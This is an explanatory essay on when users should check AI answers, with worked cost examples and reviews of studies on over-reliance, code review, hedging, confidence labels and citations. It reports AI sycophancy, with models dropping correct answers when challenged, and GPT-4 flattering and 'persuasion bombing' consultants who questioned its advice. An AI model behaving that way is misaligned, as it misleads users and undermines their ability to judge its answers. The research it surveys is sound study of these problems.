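The $2,000 covers only the shop owner's loss. If she cites a decision that doesn't exist, the landlord's lawyer may also spend hours looking for it, but she has no reason to count those hours when deciding whether to check the answer.

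With the 97.5% model, the check would be worth its $50 if an error cost everyone together $2,500. Once each of her errors costs other people more than $500, she is skipping a check that somebody ought to make. The better model still saves her $40 per answer and lets through only half a percentage point more errors, so everyone together is worse off only if an error costs the others more than $8,000. A loss that large is unlikely in a quarrel about wet stock, but easier to imagine for a program with a security hole that exposes thousands of customers. A court that fines lawyers for invented citations puts some of this loss back on the person who could have checked.

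Employees can be in the shop owner's position, with the employer as the outsider. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper in which the main reason service workers didn't validate AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. For those workers *L* was close to zero, whatever it was for the company. Axios also notes that double-checking can take up the time the tool saved, so a worker with a quota spends time on each check and gets little of the benefit.

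### Why some checks are cheap

For many useful requests, the user would struggle to produce the answer but can recognise a good one. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 1,022,117 takes a while by hand, but checking that 1,009 and 1,013 work takes only a minute. Other examples are a program that renames some files and a seating plan that keeps two cousins apart.

For other requests, checking takes as much work as doing the job. The only way to confirm the claim "No court has ruled on this question," for example, is to do the whole search again. Omissions are similarly hard to check for. Axios describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted. First-year students who used the drafts to revise their own notes generally maintained the quality. A student who has met the patient can notice that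 the duration is missing, but a colleague who reads only the note has nothing to compare it with.

A user can do only part of a check. Suppose the shop owner's $50 check consists of a $5 search for the decision's name, which catches invented decisions (half of all errors), and a $45 reading of the judgment, which catches a further 30%. With the 97.5% model, the search prevents an average loss of $25 and the reading only $15, so she should only search. She then acts on errors in 1.25% of cases, at an expected cost of $30, including the search. Splitting the check shifts the range of accuracies where a better model leads her to act on more errors, but doesn't eliminate it. With a 95% model she would also skip the reading and act on errors in 2.5% of cases, compared with 2% with the 90% model, where both parts are worth doing.

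Expertise lowers the cost of a check and raises the share of errors it finds. If a lawyer needs $20 worth of her own time to read the judgment and would catch 95% of errors, checking is worth the cost until the model is about 99% reliable, compared with 96.9% for the shop owner. So as models become more reliable, checking first stops being worth the cost for the people who are least able to spot a bad answer and most need protection from one.

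### Audits and spot checks

Economists have studied a related decision since 1979, when Robert Townsend published *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In his model, a borrower can see his project's profits, but the investor who funded it must pay for an audit to see them. Townsend found that a good contract can look much like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor audits him only when he claims he can't pay it, since she has no reason to check if he pays in full.

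Auditing at random can be cheaper still. Suppose the borrower earned $100 and owes $60, but could claim to have earned only $20 and hand that over. He keeps $40 if he is honest and $80 if he lies, or nothing if an audit catches the lie. With a 50% chance of an audit, lying also leaves him with $40 on average, so auditing slightly more than half of such claims is enough to keep him honest.

Random audits work because the borrower is afraid of them. A language model doesn't take more care because the user might check, so a user who checks a random half of its answers can expect to find at most half of the errors and deters none. An employer who spot-checks a paralegal's use of the model does get a deterrent effect, because the paralegal takes more care. The user does better to check the answers where an error is likely or expensive. Training can favour agreeable answers, so a decision that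 exactly matches what the shop owner hoped for probably deserves a closer look than one that goes against her. This may loosely parallel Townsend's model, in which the investor audits the claims that a dishonest borrower would want to make.

Spot checks can also show how reliable a model is, but one person is unlikely to make enough of them. With a check that finds 80% of errors, the shop owner would need to check about 150 answers in a row without finding an error before she could say, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong less than 2.5% of the time. At $50 per check, she would spend about $7,500 to protect herself against a $2,000 loss. A company that asks thousands of similar questions can easily afford this.

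### Whether people weigh costs and benefits

People might trust or distrust machines by temperament, without weighing whether checking an answer is worth the effort. Much of the earlier research on over-reliance (accepting a system's answer when it is wrong) suggested this. Experimenters expected people to catch more errors when the system explained its answers, but the explanations usually didn't help.

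Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explained those results differently. In the earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people no reason to check more. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the system's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage.

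In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance on the AI. In harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance because following them was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers earned higher pay. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

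As the rule predicts, people in these experiments checked more when *c* fell and when they had more to gain. The results don't show that people check the right amount. A maze solution is also easy to check, since anyone who traces the path can see whether it leads out. Part of the shop owner's trouble is that she could read the whole judgment and still miss the error. The experiments varied the effort of checking far more than the chance that someone who made the effort would succeed.

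Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that forced people to think, for example by making them wait for the explanation. These measures reduced over-reliance, but they also made people reject more correct suggestions. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the rest. This difference is consistent with people checking more when they think errors are likely. People who had more kinds of trouble also consulted more sources, but the correlation was weak (0.147). The high percentages may exaggerate how much people check. The question was only whether they verify at all, so someone who looks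 up one answer a month could truthfully say yes, and people tend to overstate habits they think they should have.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

Programming provides better measurements because code-sharing software records who reviewed what. To change the code, a programmer submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change takes effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

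The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If these figures are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

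The rule suggests two explanations. When twice as much work is waiting, a reviewer's time is more valuable, so spending the same number of minutes on a check is harder to justify. Or reviewers may have come to expect fewer errors. The company's records can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether someone who approved a change without comment had read it.

The results also don't show that the missing reviews did much harm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet. Dropping some reviews was sensible if reviewers had mostly been approving sound work, but two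 weeks is too short to reveal the harm if they had been catching slow-acting faults such as security holes.

This evidence comes from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target that counted pull requests, but similar things seem to happen elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these, contributions from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

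It isn't clear that AI-written code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong et al. of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds at their company, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval.

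### Asking the model whether it is sure

The easiest check is to question the model about its answer. This takes seconds and needs no expertise, so it would be worth doing even if it found only a few errors, provided that the model's response depended on whether the answer was right.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models to judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed between 4% and 11% of the answers, depending on the model. Telling the model it was wrong changed between 15% and 34%. When contradicted, models on average abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of trials and a wrong one in 6.1%. So about three-quarters of the abandoned answers had been right, compared with about 60% of all first answers.

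There are reasons not to rely on these numbers. Jittham's figures aren't quite consistent, because the changed answers imply that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, while the paper reports a fall of 6.3. The models are old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were not much better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for keeping their original answers. The experiment also contradicted every answer, right or wrong, and a user who objects only when she has a reason should do better.

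Other models have defended their answers instead. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, researchers from Harvard, MIT and Warwick studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model first added more statistics to support it. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised transparency, but usually repeated the recommendation. It then gave a wider mix of arguments that read like a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

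*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include people who never challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation if a professor challenged it. This is a fair criticism of the word "bombing". If the recommendation was defensible, it was reasonable to defend it, and counting rhetorical tactics doesn't measure how often a consultant with a sound objection gave in.

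Whichever kind of model the user has, its reaction is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, so *d* in the rule is low. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat. Questioning the model can still help if it produces something the user can check elsewhere, such as the paragraph of the judgment that supports her claim. Hila calls such material verifiable disclosure, meaning output that the user can check independently with less work. Citations are the most familiar example.

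### Five ways of using a model

People who use a model every day don't work out *p* × *d* × *L* for each answer. They settle into habits, and Hila sorts these into five strategies:

- In reflective augmentation, the user treats answers as prompts for her own thinking and adopts a conclusion only when she can reconstruct the reasons for it.
- In collaborative synthesis, she and the model refine a draft over several turns.
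- In supervisory verification, the model produces an answer and she audits it before use.
- In selective offloading, she chooses among the other strategies according to the stakes.
- In instrumental delegation, she accepts what the model gives her unless an error is obvious.

Selective offloading is the strategy closest to the checking rule. Hila proposes that people switch strategies depending on how competent the model seems, how noticeable its errors are, and how burdensome checking feels. Someone who values speed and initially trusts the model may drift into delegation and stay there, because she rarely notices errors she doesn't look for. A cautious user may begin by auditing everything, tire of it, and end up checking only what matters.

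Hila then argues that habits which suit each person can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two freelancers use a model to write market reports for clients who can't tell whether anyone checked them. If both check, each gets a payoff of 3. If one stops checking, she delivers more reports and gets 4, while the other loses business and gets 1. If neither checks, clients learn to pay less for all such reports and both get 2. Each gains by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and quality suffers because clients can't judge it, much as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

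Hila calls the outcome delegation lock-in. Once most people delegate, careful users fall behind and have to follow, and over time they may also lose the skill to judge the work. The formula for the benefit of delegating when *n* people do it is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* the effort they take, and *r* the advantage of working the same way as everybody else. Quality eventually falls as *n* grows, because errors spread and fewer people can catch them, but low effort and the pull of the crowd can keep people delegating anyway. Dividing quality by effort is a strong assumption, since it makes halving the effort exactly as good as doubling the quality. Few people would accept that trade for a medical question.

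Hila argues for this dilemma but did not measure how people move between strategies or whether quality falls. The dilemma also arises only under particular conditions. The shop owner has her own money at stake and isn't competing on speed, so she has little reason to copy what other users do. The freelancers might also avoid the dilemma if they could show clients which reports they had checked. Hila accepts that a stable minority of careful users could prevent lock-in, and that employers and institutions could change the payoffs by requiring audits or disclosure of sources.

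### When producing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long the consequences take to appear. The two costs divide work into four zones:

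| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As automation gets cheaper, work moves from the bottom row to the top. The cost of checking determines whether it lands in the safe zone or the risky one. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. They expect companies to also deploy AI for longer and more consequential tasks, even though these take longer to check, because each company keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. The shop owner who skips a check does the same thing, but with a smaller loss to other people. Catalini and colleagues call the harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because unverified work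 enters the economy looking just like sound work.

The number of answers matters because a user has limited time to check them. A lawyer who can spend ten hours a week on checking, at half an hour per answer, can check 20 answers. She can check them all if the model produces 20 a week, but only a tenth of them if it produces 200, even though each answer is as easy to check as before.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it when they are young, and AI is taking over those parts. They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study measured only employment, so a drop in the number of good checkers over the next twenty years is still a prediction. Catalini and colleagues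 also think that practice with AI simulations could train people faster than apprenticeships did.

The central claim, that the gap between doing work and checking it must keep growing, is also a prediction from a theoretical model. The closest thing to a test may be He et al.'s study of one company over two years. Output there grew about twice as fast as the pool of reviewers, which is consistent with the theory, but the company filled most of that gap with software.

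### Automating the check

One could reply to Catalini and colleagues that AI can reduce the cost of checking work as well as the cost of doing it. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%, and the available measures of quality didn't get worse. An automatic check can be worthwhile even if it misses most errors. If a check costs the shop owner 50 cents and catches 10% of the errors of a model that is 97.5% reliable, it prevents an average loss of $5.

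Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports that Catalini and colleagues call automatic checking a "tempting shortcut". They don't dispute that it is cheap, but they object that a model and its automatic checker may have learned the same mistakes. The checker could then approve the errors that matter, and people could become less careful as a result.

A weak check can leave a user worse off if she trusts it enough to drop a better one. Suppose the shop owner uses the 90% model and believes that an automatic checker catches 80% of its errors. She thinks only 2% of the answers are still wrong, so the $50 check would prevent an average loss of $32, and she drops it. If the checker really catches only 10% of errors, 9% of the answers are still wrong and her expected cost is about $180, up from $90 with the $50 check alone. If she had known how weak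 the checker was, she would have used both checks and reduced her expected cost to about $87.

Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants advise companies to run "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the output of the first. Catalini and colleagues warn against this. The two positions are compatible if the judge makes different mistakes from the model it judges, for example because it runs the program or opens the court's database instead of rereading the answer. A second model that only reads the same text is more likely to accept the same errors. A company can find out how much the judge misses by having people check a random sample of the answers it approved.

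## Matching trust to reliability

The shop owner decides whether to check based on how reliable she thinks the model is, so overrating it costs her money, just as overrating the automatic checker did. If she thinks the model is right 99% of the time when it is right only 90% of the time, she skips the $50 check, which raises her expected cost per answer by $110, from $90 to $200.

Trusting the model too little costs her less than trusting it too much. If the model is right 99% of the time but she believes it is right only 90% of the time, she pays $50 for the check and $4 for missed errors. Relying on the answer unchecked would have cost her $20, so she loses $34. Needless checking can never cost her more than the $50 check, but the cost of too much trust rises as the model gets worse. Distrust becomes more expensive if it makes her throw away good answers or stop using the model.

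A wrong belief about the model's reliability doesn't harm the user if it doesn't change what she does. She stops checking the model's answers once she believes it is about 96.9% reliable, so if she believes 95% and the truth is 90%, she still checks.

### Measuring trust

Trust calibration is how closely a user's reliance on a system matches the system's reliability on the task. Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting a correct answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. The shop owner may distrust a citation but still use it because her letter has to go out tonight.

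Experimenters measure reliance by giving people a mixture of right and wrong advice and counting how often they accept each kind. They measure belief by asking people how likely each answer is to be right and comparing these estimates with how often the answers are right. Suppose someone is 95% sure of 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% sure of another 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. Her confidence is off by 15 percentage points in the first group and 0 in the second, an average of 9 points over all 100 answers. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

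The error can be zero even if she has no idea which answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and she is 90% sure of everything it writes, her trust is correct on average but gives her no reason to check one answer before another. A second measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

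The shop owner would save money by knowing which kinds of answers are more reliable. Suppose half her questions are about ordinary lease terms, which the model gets right 99% of the time, and half are about court decisions, which it gets right 81% of the time. If she is 90% sure of every answer, she checks them all, at an expected cost of $90 each. If she knew the model's accuracy on each kind of question, she would check only the answers about court decisions, and her average cost would fall to $73.

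### What readers can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured as the probability it assigned internally to each answer. Users normally don't see this probability. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers with its usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

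The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates, only a little better than guessing. The models therefore contained a good deal of information about their own errors that their answers did not convey. At least for these models and questions, the user faced an information asymmetry.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. Some of this may be because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. The two models therefore got only about half of them right, and readers used to easier questions would have expected better. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

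In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version was only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them spot errors. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

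The second experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. To simulate a model that hedges when it should, Steyvers and colleagues looked at the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' confidence more closely matched the accuracy of the answers by both measures, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most readers lacked expertise in the subjects, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can check it, as the shop owner can by opening the judgment, than it was to these readers, who could do little more than guess.

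### Accepting wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested how often people act on bad answers. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random.

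People without the model solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. By the formula used for polished answers, knowing that a participant accepted the advice raises the odds that it was right by a factor of only 0.927/0.798, or about 1.16.

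The 79.8% overstates the harm the model did. People working alone also got more than half the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same obvious answer, and those who consulted the model may have done so because they were stuck. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better estimate, because it compares everyone who had access to the model with people who did not.

Access to the model raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their average accuracy with the model was about 51%, because about half of its advice was wrong. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points without the model and about 26 points with it. People who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

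Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender", though they agree that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Anyone who had used ChatGPT before the experiment had good reason to expect the model to be right more than half the time. Two further experiments had 485 and 450 participants, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. One added a 30-second time limit, and the other added payment with feedback after each puzzle. Neither change eliminated cognitive surrender. People could learn from the feedback that the model was unreliable, but not which advice to reject, because its errors were random.

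### "I'm not sure, but"

If readers can't see how uncertain a model is, the obvious remedy is for the model to tell them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express uncertainty. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested the effect of expressing it, in an experiment with 404 people and eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, the phrase was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". Everyone could also use other sources.

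| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges on half its answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges on half its answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |

When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, 67% of people's final answers were also wrong. Without any AI, 35% were wrong, so the AI accounts for about 32 percentage points of that error rate. This may be partly because people with the AI did less research. About 93% of final answers in the group without AI drew on the person's own internet search, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

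First-person hedges recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy without visibly lowering accuracy when the AI was right, although a drop does appear when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within the same group. Impersonal hedges raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. First-person hedges raised accuracy by about eight percentage points on wrong answers and lowered it by three or four on right ones.

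The value of that trade depends on how often the model is wrong. If the percentages for impersonal hedges held for a model that is right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lose about 10.5 points of accuracy on its right answers and gain 1.5 on its wrong ones. Hedging every answer would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 43% of the time. But the experimenters placed their hedges at random, so readers could not use a hedge to judge whether a particular answer was right. A model trained to be calibrated could put most of its hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong, and lose much less accuracy.

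First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while impersonal hedges didn't lower it. A provider that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they worked better.

### Labels and percentages

A provider could instead show the model's confidence next to the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such displays on 5,151 American users of AI in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a blood-pressure drug at five times the usual dose. Some screenshots showed sources, or showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer.

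On average, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 and that of incorrect answers 3.63. Among participants who saw an indication of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when the confidence shown was high and 3.62 when it was low. The displayed confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

Such displays are hard to use partly because people interpret the percentages differently, as Warren and colleagues found when they interviewed eight users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads "85%" that way will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance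 of error. Several interviewees switched between meanings during the interview.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertain relations led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but made people reject more right answers.

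Some cues that help users judge answers are accidental, such as inconsistencies in a model's explanations. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Such inconsistencies may become rarer as models write better, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues after training on human approval.

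### Prompts that make people think first

Interface designers can also interrupt users to make them think before accepting an answer, which had mixed results in the earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues described. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

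People asked to examine assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those asked to consider a changed step accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without prompts. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but their data give little reason to prefer them to no prompt. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group asked to examine assumptions even had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the group without prompts.

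Participants found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve their judgments. A company that chose its prompts by asking users which ones helped could easily choose the wrong one.

### What users learn from experience

People do lose trust in a chatbot when they discover an error. Warren and colleagues eventually told their participants whether the chatbot's answer was right. Among those who had seen an indication of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Overall, trust fell further among participants who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence.

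Warren and colleagues connect this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose trust in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake. But a rational user should also react more strongly to an error than to a right answer. Suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to be 95% or 70% accurate, so she expects 82.5% accuracy. One right answer should raise her estimate to about 84.4%, because either kind of model would probably have got it right. One wrong answer should lower it to about 73.6%, because the less accurate kind is six times as likely to make an error. The fall is nearly five times as large as the rise, so the uneven reaction in the experiment does not by itself show that people were unreasonable.

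The shop owner isn't told how reliable the model is, so she has to estimate it from the errors she notices. Suppose that when she doesn't check, she notices only a fifth of them. After 100 answers from the model that is right 90% of the time, she has noticed two errors and concludes that it is right 98% of the time. That is above the point at which checking stops being worthwhile, so she continues not to check. If she had started by checking everything, she would have found about eight errors, estimated the model's reliability at 92% and continued to check. Either habit can persist with the same model, but the expected cost per answer is $200 if she doesn't check and $90 if she does.

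Her experience is also likely to come from the wrong questions, because she mainly notices whether the model is right on matters she can judge herself, and these may well be easier for it. If it gets lease terms right 99% of the time and she expects the same of court decisions, where it is right 81% of the time, she will leave the court decisions unchecked, at an expected cost of $380 each instead of $126.

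People adjust their trust somewhat depending on the subject. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on gardening or physics. The experimenters had assigned right and wrong answers at random in all three subjects, so the lower ratings didn't reflect worse answers. Extra caution about medicine makes sense when errors could do more harm, but users also need to know where the model tends to fail.

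Even with practice, people do not necessarily learn quickly how much to trust AI systems. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) turned Akerlof's market for lemons into a game in which people completed tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Without information about the systems, people delegated too little when bad ones were rare and too much when they were common. They learned only slightly over the ten rounds.

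In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, telling people each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid bad systems. It improved their results enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it didn't change how often they delegated. When people were told both facts in a market with many bad systems, they avoided the bad ones but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. They already knew everything important about the systems, so better information would not have fixed their under-reliance. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one cause, and some people may prefer to decide for themselves.

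### Persuasion

A model that argues well could make bad calibration worse. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results make it harder to assume that ordinary readers will resist a well-argued wrong answer.

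However, they don't measure over-reliance on answers to factual questions. A debater or canvasser succeeds by moving the listener toward their side. When the shop owner asks whether a decision exists, being persuaded helps her if the answer is true. The model's usefulness to her therefore depends on how much better it is at convincing her of right answers than of wrong ones. A model that convinced readers of 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones would guide them better than one that convinced them of 60% and 50%, even though it would also be more persuasive when wrong.

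The experiments on factual answers suggest that some features of an answer persuade readers equally well whether it is right or wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's replies to the consultants who questioned its advice, because a convincing defence is useful evidence only if the model would have defended a wrong recommendation less convincingly.

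### What a warning or a label is worth

Many products warn users that the AI can make mistakes. Such a warning applies to every answer, so it can change a user's average trust but can't help her tell right answers from wrong ones. If it lowers the shop owner's belief from 99% to 95%, she starts checking. This saves her $110 per answer if the model is actually right 90% of the time, but costs her $34 per answer if it is right 99% of the time. An accuracy figure for questions like hers would be better than a warning, because it would lower her trust only if her trust was too high.

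An accurate confidence label on each answer can help more. Suppose the model that is right 90% of the time marks 80 of every 100 answers "high confidence" and the other 20 "low confidence", and only one of its ten errors is among the 80. If the shop owner notices the labels and checks only the "low confidence" answers, her expected cost falls to $66 per answer, compared with $90 if she checks them all.

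Suppose instead that the model assigns the same labels at random, so that eight of the ten errors are among the 80 answers marked "high". If she still checks only the other 20, her expected cost rises to $178. Relying on good labels saves her $24 per answer and relying on worthless ones costs her an extra $88, but she can't tell from the labels alone which kind she has.

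## Citations as a way to make checking cheaper

Unlike a confidence label, which the shop owner has to take on trust, a citation lets her check the answer against its source. If the answer includes only the names of the parties and a year, she has to find the decision and read through it, which costs her $50. A link to the relevant paragraph of the judgment might reduce that to $10, because she can look in one place.

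With the model that is right 97.5% of the time, a check is worth $40, so she skips it if it costs $50 and makes it if it costs $10. At $10, the check lowers her expected cost per answer from $50 to $20, with $10 for the check and $10 for the errors it misses. A quick look may catch fewer errors than a full reading. But even if it caught only half of all errors instead of 80%, it would prevent $25 in expected losses, and her expected cost would be $35.

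But she may also take the citation itself as a sign that the answer is right. If it raises her belief from 97.5% to 99.8%, she thinks a check would prevent an average loss of only $3.20, so she skips it even at $10 and her expected cost is $50 again. The benefit she sees in checking has fallen to less than a tenth of what it was, while the cost of checking has fallen only to a fifth. She gains from the citation only if her belief stays below about 99.4%, the point at which a $10 check stops seeming worthwhile.

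A citation can even do harm when she uses the model that is right 90% of the time. Without a citation, she makes the $50 check, and her expected cost is $90. A citation that reduces the cost of checking to $10 would lower that to $50, but if she skips the check because the answer has a citation, her expected cost rises to $200.

By the formula used for polished answers, a citation would justify raising her confidence from 97.5% to 99.8% only if right answers were nearly 13 times as likely as wrong ones to have one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers about the news and was right in 85.0%. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 85% of its wrong answers had citations, so a citation could multiply the odds that an answer was right by at most about 1.17. Across the six chatbots in that study, the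 ones that cited more often were not significantly more accurate, though six is too few to rule out a connection.

### How systems produce citations

*MagTrace* (2026) used questions about the magnetic order of materials to compare citations a model wrote from memory with citations it wrote after searching. It scored the citations on whether the papers existed, were eligible and supported the claims. The score was 0.425 from memory, 0.812 after a single search and 0.867 for a full research agent, so the single search produced most of the improvement.

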